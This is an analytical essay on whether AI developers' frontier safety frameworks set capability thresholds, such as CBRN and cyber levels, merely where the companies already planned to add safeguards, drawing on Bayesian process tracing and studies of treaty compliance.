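# Were AI Developers' Capability Thresholds Set Where They Already Planned to Act?

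## What is a capability threshold meant to make a developer do?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states how it will handle the most severe risks from its own models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. The companies that publish these documents are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The dates for these two come from the entries *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI governance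 documents.

Sixteen companies promised to write frontier AI safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea behind these policies in 2023. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

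### The if-then form

A capability threshold is the condition in a company's promise. If a model can do a named dangerous thing, the company will have stated protections in place before going further. Those protections are the required safeguards, and a company's decision to apply them to a particular model is an activation.

A model might be able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) discusses nearly the same case. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build such a weapon already, and the fear is that a model would make the training unnecessary. The developer therefore has to prevent users from getting this help, by restricting what they can do, monitoring them, or training the model to refuse with very high reliability. It also has to prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers set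 during training, because a thief could use them to run a copy with none of the developer's restrictions.

METR attached a different consequence to each failure. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to withhold the model from both the public and its own staff. A developer that could not protect the weights would have to secure them as well as it could and stop developing more models with the same ability until its security was adequate. A developer with both protections in place could continue. METR expected the dangerous ability to arrive together with very useful ones, such as in medical research, and did not want to ban it outright.

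### Three frameworks and their levels

All three main frameworks contain a threshold close to the one in this example. METR collected the wording in December 2025, when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's was at version 3.0. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer | Threshold | Ability that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining a CBRN weapon and deploying it |
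| OpenAI | High (biological and chemical) | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic uses CBRN-3 to name an ability and ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, to name the protections against misuse and theft that a model with that ability requires. Most earlier models ran under the lighter ASL-2. Anthropic (2026) explained that its first policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, because the company could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. Before Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, the policy required a model to be either far enough below the thresholds or covered by ASL-3. If a model needed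 ASL-3 and the company could not put it in place immediately, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels." This is much less strict than METR's instruction to withhold the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Both levels concern severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier. OpenAI must have appropriate security while it develops such a model and safeguards in place before it deploys one. A Critical model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place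 during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 it had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and it required itself to halt further development of any Critical model until it had. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in September 2026, when it judged that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. Below each level it sets an "alert threshold", meant to give warning while there is still time to respond. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less extreme. The framework is noticeably looser than METR's sketch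 about what the company must do when a model reaches a level. Google may wait until then to choose specific mitigations. For misuse risks, the framework requires safeguards on how people use the model only for external deployment, so internal use and further development can proceed without them. The security of the weights is a separate condition.

### Who decides that a model has reached one?

The company does. The thresholds are descriptions in ordinary language, and no test score corresponds to "meaningful" help, so somebody has to exercise judgment.

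OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how this works. It runs automated tests, each with an "indicative" score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. It can add "deep dives", which include probing by human experts and studies in a real laboratory. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group weighs all the evidence and can conclude that the model is over or under the threshold, or ask for more research. It also assesses whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a launch warrants it and suitable ones are available.

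Anthropic's procedure required a Capability Report, in which staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from the threshold and recommend what to do about deployment. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the document. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's "safety case review", which takes place before an external launch once a model has reached a critical level. The company must show in detail how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. Google also makes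 its own judgment, in this case about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The provisions that METR quotes from California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI do not specify where a threshold should be set. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and describe the thresholds they use. The Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

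### What the policies were for

METR gave its reasons in 2023. Anthropic gave its fullest account of its own reasons in retrospect, in February 2026, alongside a major change to the policy. The two accounts agree on most points.

METR and Anthropic both wanted an internal forcing function, a constraint that gets people to do work they would otherwise put off. A company that has said it will not launch without strong protections has a reason to build them early, and its staff know which ones come first. METR wrote that such a policy "commits an AI developer to succeed at these protective measures" as a condition of building more capable models. Anthropic hoped that making safeguards a requirement for training and launching models would show a growing organisation how much the safeguards mattered.

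METR and Anthropic also thought the policies could inform regulation, because companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly and governments could later adopt what worked. METR wrote that it did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for law and expected them to be insufficient. It revised that paragraph a month after publication because readers worried that it had suggested otherwise. METR also thought that outsiders would probably demand more than developers had imposed on themselves. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy its policy, in what it called a "race to the top".

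Supporters also hoped thresholds would help people agree about risk. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and someone who thinks the worry is premature can both accept a promise to stop if a specific danger appears, and METR presented this as a main attraction. Anthropic pictured the crossing of a threshold as a public event in which it would protect its own model and take the evidence to governments and other companies so that they would act too. All of this depends on tests that give a clear answer. METR warned at the time that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of catching early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

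### Was a pause part of the plan?

Many readers in 2023 took the policies as promises to stop, and with good reason. METR's list of what a good policy contains includes whether the developer is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP is its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's models outpace its safety procedures. An Anthropic researcher defended the approach in an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

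Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing and language of its proposal and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, gives a different account. He has since written that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in METR's design the pause is a penalty for not having safeguards ready, meant to get them built. The penalty still has to be credible, though, and Anthropic's 2023 statement gave readers no reason to think the company regarded a pause as secondary.

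The 2023 proposal included an exception that affects how far the promise could be relied on. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. It therefore suggested that, in some scenarios, a company might keep scaling if it believed that other developers' work posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted every other means of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

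Later frameworks also have provisions about competitors, but these demand less of the developer. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It does not have to declare its own work unsafe. Google treats weak safeguards on other companies' equally capable models as an ordinary factor in deciding whether the risk of its own release is acceptable.

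### The suspicion

The company bound by a threshold also writes it, chooses the safeguards that go with it, runs and interprets the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also rewrite the document. It knows when its next model is due and which protections its engineers would build anyway, for commercial or legal reasons or because they think it right. Developers may have used this position, deliberately or not, to set thresholds that required nothing beyond what they already planned to do. If so, their conditional promises only described their existing plans, and the penalty for breaking them was never going to apply.

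One possibility is that a developer set its threshold to fit its existing plans. It foresaw roughly which safeguards it would have and when, and set the threshold at about the level of ability it expected its models to have by then. Thresholds for abilities that nobody knew how to safeguard against would then be left vague or set far off. Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 fits this pattern, although the company's explanation, that it was too early to specify the protections, is reasonable.

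Alternatively, the threshold may have been sound, but the developer chose when to declare it crossed. A phrase like "significantly help" is vague enough that a model could be judged above or below the threshold over a long stretch of progress. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that pre-set levels were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. During that stretch, a company could keep judging its models to be below the threshold until its safeguards were ready, and then announce that a model had crossed it.

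Neither version is easy to test from outside. METR's stated aim was to keep protective measures ahead of dangerous capabilities, so if a threshold works as intended, the safeguards are ready when a model reaches it. They would also be ready if the company had set the threshold, or made the announcement, at a point where it already planned to have them.

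## When does a threshold change what a developer does?

A safety framework's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if it had never published the framework. Comparing three dates shows how such an effect can arise and why people outside the company have so much trouble seeing it.

### Three dates

Suppose a developer is building a model that will reach a capability threshold. Without a framework, the developer would launch the model in month L. The required safeguards would be ready in month R0 without a framework and in month R1 with one.

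A developer that follows its framework launches once both the product and the safeguards are ready, in month max(L, R1). The delay effect is the number of months by which the framework holds back the launch, max(0, R1 − L). It is zero when the safeguards are ready by month L, because having them early does not bring the launch forward. The preparation effect is the number of months by which the framework speeds up the safeguards, R0 − R1.

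Here are three invented cases, in months from the start of the project:

| Case | L | R0 | R1 | Launch | Delay effect | Preparation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |

In case A, the developer would have had its safeguards ready in month 9 anyway, so it complies fully with its framework without changing what it does. In case B, the safeguards would not have been ready until month 16, and without a framework the developer would have sold an unprotected model for six months. Because it has promised not to, it moves engineers onto the safeguards early and finishes them just in time for the launch. In case C, the developer starts from the same position but makes up only half of the six-month gap, so it delays its launch by three months.

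The framework prevents six months of unprotected use in both B and C. If the safeguards arrive on or after the planned launch date, the delay and preparation effects add up to R0 − L, so each month of extra preparation shortens the delay by a month. A framework that worked very well would therefore cause few delays.

Cases A and B look identical from outside because in both, the company launches its model in month 10, announces that the model needs stronger safeguards, and has them running. Only the company knows whether the safeguards were ready in month 9 or month 10. Nobody can observe R0 in case B, because it is the date of something that never happened, and even the company's staff may have only a rough idea of it.

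No trigger forced a delay in A or B, but the framework had an effect in B and none in A. A critic who concludes that a framework had no effect because no trigger forced a delay therefore has to rule out B. The trigger in C was clearly binding, since it forced the company to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made at that time. The trigger in B may also have been binding if the engineers had other valuable work to do, but the launch date would not reveal the work they gave up.

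### What the dates leave out

The formula for the launch date assumes that the company treats its framework as binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks leave companies discretion about pausing, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". With such wording, a company whose safeguards are due in month 13 might launch in month 10 and still comply. The threat of a delay, which drives the extra work in case B, is also weaker.

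Outsiders do not observe L either, only an announced launch date, if there is one. A company that expects its safeguards to be ready in month 13 can plan from the start to launch then and never announce a delay, in which case C also looks like A.

A framework can also change how strong safeguards are without changing when they are introduced. Suppose a company would have had a filter in month 9 either way, but the filter stops 95 in 100 dangerous requests with the framework and would have stopped 70 without it. Both effects in the table would be zero. Karnofsky makes a claim of this kind in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) without the framework.

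A framework may also keep a company from weakening its protections after launch. Filters sometimes block harmless requests, and customers complain, so a company with no framework might install a filter in month 9 and loosen it in month 15. Karnofsky reports that when Anthropic staff discuss changes to the filters, someone often points out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report on its safeguards. At a company like that, every date could match case A even though the framework kept the protections from being weakened later.

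### How much does an on-time launch prove?

An on-time launch is weak evidence that the framework changed nothing. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) sets out a method for quantifying the strength of such evidence when comparing two explanations of a single case. The starting odds of the first explanation against the second are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The result is the new odds.

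Suppose that if thresholds simply follow existing plans, 90% of activations involve no forced delay, and the other 10% are cases where the plans went wrong. If thresholds instead work by prompting preparation, suppose the figure is 60%, because preparation sometimes falls short, as in case C. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. An activation with no forced delay would then favour "thresholds follow plans" by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of that one from 50% to 60%, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to 27%.

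Fairfield and Charman recommend converting such ratios to decibels, the logarithmic scale for sound, because people judge differences in loudness fairly well. A ratio of 1.5 is 1.8 decibels. They put the smallest change a listener can notice at about 3 decibels, and suggest about 30 for evidence that decides between two explanations.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of activations go ahead on time when developers prepare for them. If 85% did, the ratio would fall to about 1.06, and an on-time launch would be almost no evidence either way. If only 30% did, the ratio would be 3. A forced delay is more informative than an on-time launch. With the original figures, a delay has a 40% chance if developers were preparing and a 10% chance under the other explanation, so seeing one moves even odds to 80:20 in favour of preparation. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 therefore deserve a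 closer look than another on-time launch.

Fairfield and Charman warn that any numbers of this kind are partly arbitrary. They also insist on spelling out the rival explanation. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. With AI thresholds, there are more than two explanations. A company that put off declaring a crossing until its safeguards were ready would also launch on time. The same company might have one threshold that follows its plans and another that changes them.

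### Why five launches are not five pieces of evidence

Suppose five activations have occurred and none forced a delay. Raising 1.5 to the fifth power gives 7.6, which would take someone from even odds to 88% confidence that thresholds follow plans. But this calculation is valid only if each activation provides independent evidence.

A threshold often doesn't change what a developer does. A company that has built filters for one model can run them on the next with much less work. Once the first launch has gone smoothly, a second smooth launch at the same threshold is close to certain under either explanation, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Under the rules of probability, each new piece of evidence must be judged given the earlier ones, and Fairfield and Charman suggest treating similar information from similar sources as a single piece.

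Different companies' decisions are not independent either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Google DeepMind compares its models with those that are "widely available", and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. One company's release can therefore affect whether another company's threshold applies. Companies also follow similar procedures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks commonly call for developers to test a model's capabilities before adding safeguards and to analyze the remaining risk afterwards. If the five activations provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

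Companies also copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic reports that some other developers have built filters against biological weapons similar to its own. This makes R0 harder even to define. For OpenAI, R0 could be the date its safeguards would have been ready if Anthropic had a framework but OpenAI didn't, or if no company had one. The second date might be much later, in which case studying one company at a time would miss most of the frameworks' effect.

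### The same argument about treaties

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem since the 1990s. One group of scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, arguing that states choose which treaties to make and that most treaties ask for only modest changes from what states would have done anyway.

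They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the local orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district with no cuts. Players in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

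Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to know a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Several well-known treaties look shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the SALT arms talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any. Most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

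They argue that deeper promises need heavier penalties. In their example, two states each charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because beyond that point a state gains more from cheating than it loses from retaliation.

In one respect, the argument applies more strongly to safety frameworks than to treaties, because states have to negotiate a treaty with each other, while a developer writes its framework alone and can rewrite it. We would therefore expect such promises to require little of the developer. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it could have defined its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Karnofsky thinks a company that made a commitment only to look good would probably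 abandon it once it clearly became a burden. If he is right, the commitments still in force at any time will tend to be those that have not yet been much of a burden, which makes a good record of compliance even less impressive.

Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for this kind of selection in data on up to 133 members of the International Monetary Fund. Members that sign Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Signatories impose fewer restrictions than other members, but much of the change came before they signed. In roughly the last four years before signature, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Von Stein concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain members.

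Restrictions would fall before signature in case A, if governments lifted them for their own reasons and then signed, but also in case B, if governments that wanted to sign lifted them to prepare. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) made this point in reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, and argued that compliance in anticipation of a treaty should count as one of its effects.

Simmons and Hopkins mainly objected that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, but signing also stakes their reputation, which gives them a reason to resist restrictions when a crisis later makes them tempting. To estimate the effect, Simmons and Hopkins matched 42 to 47 signings with periods in which very similar countries did not sign. Signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in the year after signing,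 but the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as a government's private determination.

Evidence that developers promised what suited them does not show that the promises had no further effect. Simmons and Hopkins are right about that logic, but their method is much harder to apply to AI. They could choose their comparisons from 1,634 country-periods, whereas only about a dozen AI companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises from 2023 and found that the high scorers tended to be early signatories. This could be because the companies that already cared most signed first, or because the promises worked and the early signatories had had longer to act on them.

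### What would tell case A from case B?

Since launch dates cannot separate the two cases, the useful evidence is about how the company planned, built and later maintained its safeguards.

| Evidence | Expected in case A | Expected in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules from before the framework | Safeguards due by the planned launch | Safeguards due long after it, or not planned |
| Staffing and budgets after adoption | No shift because of the threshold | People and money moved to safeguards to meet the threshold |
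| Drafts of the framework | Drafters fit the requirements to existing product plans | Engineers warn that they cannot meet the requirements on current plans |
| Launch reviews | Little doubt that the safeguards will be ready | Warnings that the launch may slip |
| Similar developers without such a threshold | Similar safeguards at about the same time | Later, weaker or no safeguards |
| After the company drops the requirement | Safeguards stay | Safeguards weaken, or later models lack them |

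Some of this evidence would prove far more than the rest. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) describes a "hoop test" as one that an explanation must pass to survive, although passing does not prove it right. A hoop test for Case B is whether some of the work on safeguards started, sped up or expanded because the company had adopted a threshold or expected to. If engineers had finished the work before anyone proposed a threshold, Case B is wrong.

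A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation if found, but its absence weakens the explanation only a little. For case B, it could be two internal schedules, one from before the framework with the safeguards in month 16, and a later one with the safeguards in month 10 and the threshold listed as the reason. For case A, it would be a schedule from before the framework that already had the safeguards in month 9. An on-time launch is weaker evidence, which Collier calls a "straw in the wind".

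Companies rarely publish their internal schedules, so outsiders depend heavily on what companies and their staff choose to disclose. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that a particular person made a statement, and asking how likely that person would be to make it under each explanation. A company that has published a framework has good reason to credit it with success in both case A and case B, so its praise for its own policy is only weak evidence of which case is true. An admission against the company's interest, such as an executive conceding that the safeguards were coming anyway, is stronger evidence.

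Comparisons with other developers are easier to make from public information, but copying distorts them. A company with no threshold of its own may copy a filter that a rival built because of its framework. The two companies would then have similar safeguards at similar times, as in case A, even though the rival's framework led to both.

The last row of the table also needs careful reading, because building a filter takes more work than keeping one. A company that keeps its filter after dropping the requirement might never have built it without the requirement. If the company loosens the filter soon afterwards, and neither the danger nor the technology has changed, that is much better evidence that it had kept the filter because of the requirement.

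## How did developers choose the thresholds and the safeguards attached to them?

The frameworks are the main public evidence of how companies chose their thresholds, and the companies often explained their revisions. Anthropic rewrote its 2023 policy in October 2024 and extended it in March 2025. OpenAI replaced its December 2023 beta framework in April 2025. These changes came before the first major activation of safeguards, in May 2025.

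Anthropic and OpenAI both set the first threshold that required demanding new safeguards just above the capabilities of their current models. Anthropic noted in September 2023 that its commitments did not change any current use of Claude, apart from safety practices it already followed. Tests of biology and autonomy had placed a model similar to Claude 2 strictly below ASL-3. But Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would qualify, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly judged that its best models could not yet cause severe harm even without safeguards, but that their successors soon might. A company might set a threshold this way to delay stricter safeguards, or because it was honestly worried about its next model.

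### The wording in biology and cybersecurity

The table compares the first versions with those in force in April 2025. OpenAI's 2023 wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Threshold | 2023 | April 2025 | Trigger moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (ASL-3) | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | Both ways |
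| Anthropic, cyber (ASL-3) | Same general test as for biology | No threshold, only continuing assessment | Later |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | An expert can develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training in the field can create a CBRN threat | A novice can create a known biological or chemical threat | Mostly later |
| OpenAI, biology (Critical) | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone at all can create a known one, or the model can do the whole job itself | The same, without "anyone at all" | Later |
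| OpenAI, cyber (High) | The model finds high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a detailed attack plan from start to finish | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Slightly earlier |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | The model develops zero-day exploits across all software projects, or devises and executes new kinds of attack | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Earlier |

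Anthropic's 2023 test for biology counted any route to greater risk, including cheaper attacks and new methods. The October 2024 version counts only help to people with basic training. A model that mainly helped skilled biologists invent something new could have met the first test but not the second. In March 2025, Anthropic added a high threshold for expert teams, CBRN-4, which a model meets only if it can bring people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme.

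Other changes to the same threshold made it easier to reach. The new test covers weapons in general and doesn't require the harm to be catastrophic. It also compares the model's help with the online resources of 2023, just as OpenAI's new test uses the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as AI help becomes ordinary, so a company that wanted to keep postponing a crossing would have had little reason to choose one.

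Anthropic's policy was also loosely drafted. Its main text refers to help with making or obtaining a weapon "and" deploying it, while the detailed definition in the appendix uses "or". Under the "or" wording, significant help with any one step is enough, so a model could cross the threshold much sooner. The March 2025 revision kept both versions.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's new biological thresholds stronger and its cyber thresholds essentially unchanged. The biological definitions are clearer, but OpenAI removed one way of reaching High and one way of reaching Critical, and each removal can only make the threshold harder to reach. The new cyber thresholds require somewhat less than the old ones.

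### Triggers that the companies withdrew

Anthropic's first policy had a second route to ASL-3, through autonomy, and set a numerical threshold for this one. The company listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic would then have had to put ASL-3 security in place before training further.

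In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and aim to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place, but the stronger safeguards would no longer be automatic. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at this level called for ASL-3. It added a new threshold in the same area, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or to speed up AI progress dramatically. This is much harder than passing half of a set of one-day programming tasks.

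Anthropic's explanation is believable, since a model that can do a day's programming is not obviously catastrophic. It also shows that the company had not derived this trigger from a settled view of the risk. Anthropic withdrew the trigger before any of its models had reached it, so a count of only the thresholds that models reached leaves out this change and any others like it.

Anthropic removed the cyber trigger in the same revision. It wrote that it did not yet know where to set the threshold or which safeguards to attach to it, and that the same cyber abilities might help defenders enough to make ASL-3 unnecessary.

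OpenAI removed its persuasion category. In the beta, a model reached High if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed a society-wide response. Mowshowitz objected that no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He also objected to a new rule that OpenAI would track only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that people whom a model had persuaded might not want to stop it, so a harm that seemed reversible might not be.

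### The margin below the line

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a safety buffer so that the company would not discover too late that a model had crossed a threshold. The buffer was measured in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 10. If a model tested at 9.9 units just missed the trigger, the next test would come at about 40, a third below the danger point.

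In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It removed the sixfold figure in October 2024. It also raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

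Both changes could delay a trigger, but Anthropic also made one that could bring it forward. If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would now act as though the model had crossed it. The harder it is to prove that a model lacks an ability, the earlier the trigger comes. Anthropic already expected there might be a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that a model was close to the threshold nor rule out the risk. The rule led to the ASL-3 activation in May 2025, so on balance the 2024 revision probably made the biological threshold easier to trigger.

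OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards once a system appeared likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, but it did not set a numerical margin. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that this left a gap. A test shows only the least that a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities, so a cautious developer would leave a margin. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to provide one.

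### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded each risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. In 2025 OpenAI kept only High and Critical because the lower levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work." That explanation is consistent with the old rules, which let OpenAI deploy any model that scored Medium or below after safeguards were applied, so a move from Low to Medium did not delay a launch.

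Mowshowitz agreed that any decent model would by then be at least Medium, but he was sorry to lose the scale. He had used it to place GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 out of 4 for cybersecurity, with 4 as Critical. In the beta, a model reached Medium in biology if it meaningfully helped people who were already experts, and in cybersecurity if it made attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. Outsiders could use these ratings to judge roughly how far a model was from High. Removing them left the threshold for High unchanged, but it took away a public sign that a model was getting close, which gives a company more freedom over when to announce that a model has crossed the threshold.

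OpenAI also changed what a High rating meant for a launch. Under the beta, it tested each model with and without safeguards and could not deploy one that still scored High with them. Under the new version, it rates the model's underlying ability and decides separately whether the safeguards are good enough. Mowshowitz called this a large retreat on the commitments, although he did not think it changed much in practice. Stein-Perlman thought the old method was deeply confused, and he has the better argument. Quite shallow safeguards could have satisfied the old rule, even though it sounded stricter, because a model that refuses plain requests will look safe on a test of dangerous ability even if a simple jailbreak gets the answers out of it.

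### Did the safeguards come from the risk or from the plan?

The most direct testimony comes from Karnofsky, who wrote in 2026 that the targets in these policies came from abstract views about which protections would make the risk low, not from a judgment about what was ambitious but achievable. If he is right, the companies did not simply write down what they already planned to do.

His testimony is better evidence about METR's proposal than about Anthropic's drafting, because he worked on the proposal but began advising Anthropic closely only about a year after the company adopted its policy. When he wrote this, he was also defending the decision to replace the old requirements, and his case was stronger if they had been impractical from the start. But he was also admitting his own mistake, which makes the statement more credible.

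Karnofsky also explained why he favored such targets at the time, and one of his reasons supports the critics. He had assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on targets that weren't. If they did, the requirements that survived were the ones they thought they could meet, but he does not report that they did. He had also hoped that some targets would prove easier than they looked, and he thought others were worth agreeing on even if nobody could reach them yet.

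The level of detail in the first policy is what one would expect if Anthropic had filtered the targets in this way. The policy described the ASL-3 safeguards closely, including many dozens of hours of attempted misuse by world-class experts in each subject, automated detection, and logs kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic said it was already preparing these measures. For ASL-4, it offered only a guess, which included security strong enough to make theft prohibitively costly even for a state. It expected this to need new research and several years of planning, and did not commit to it.

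Anthropic's 2023 rules did limit how long it could leave ASL-4 undefined, however. If a model came close to that level, the company could not resume training until it had defined the level and put the matching security in place. It had also promised to define the ASL-4 abilities and tests before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, but in the same revision it published two thresholds that it expected to require ASL-4 protections or stronger. The company therefore described the next set of dangerous abilities more or less on time, and left most details of the safeguards to "a future update". OpenAI did much the same with its Critical threshold.

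By October 2024, Anthropic was openly considering feasibility. It wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier development in setting its standards, and that the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning." It therefore seems unlikely that Anthropic based its targets only on an abstract view of the risk. That month, it also reported that many of its planned ASL-3 security measures were already in place and that its teams were building the protections against misuse.

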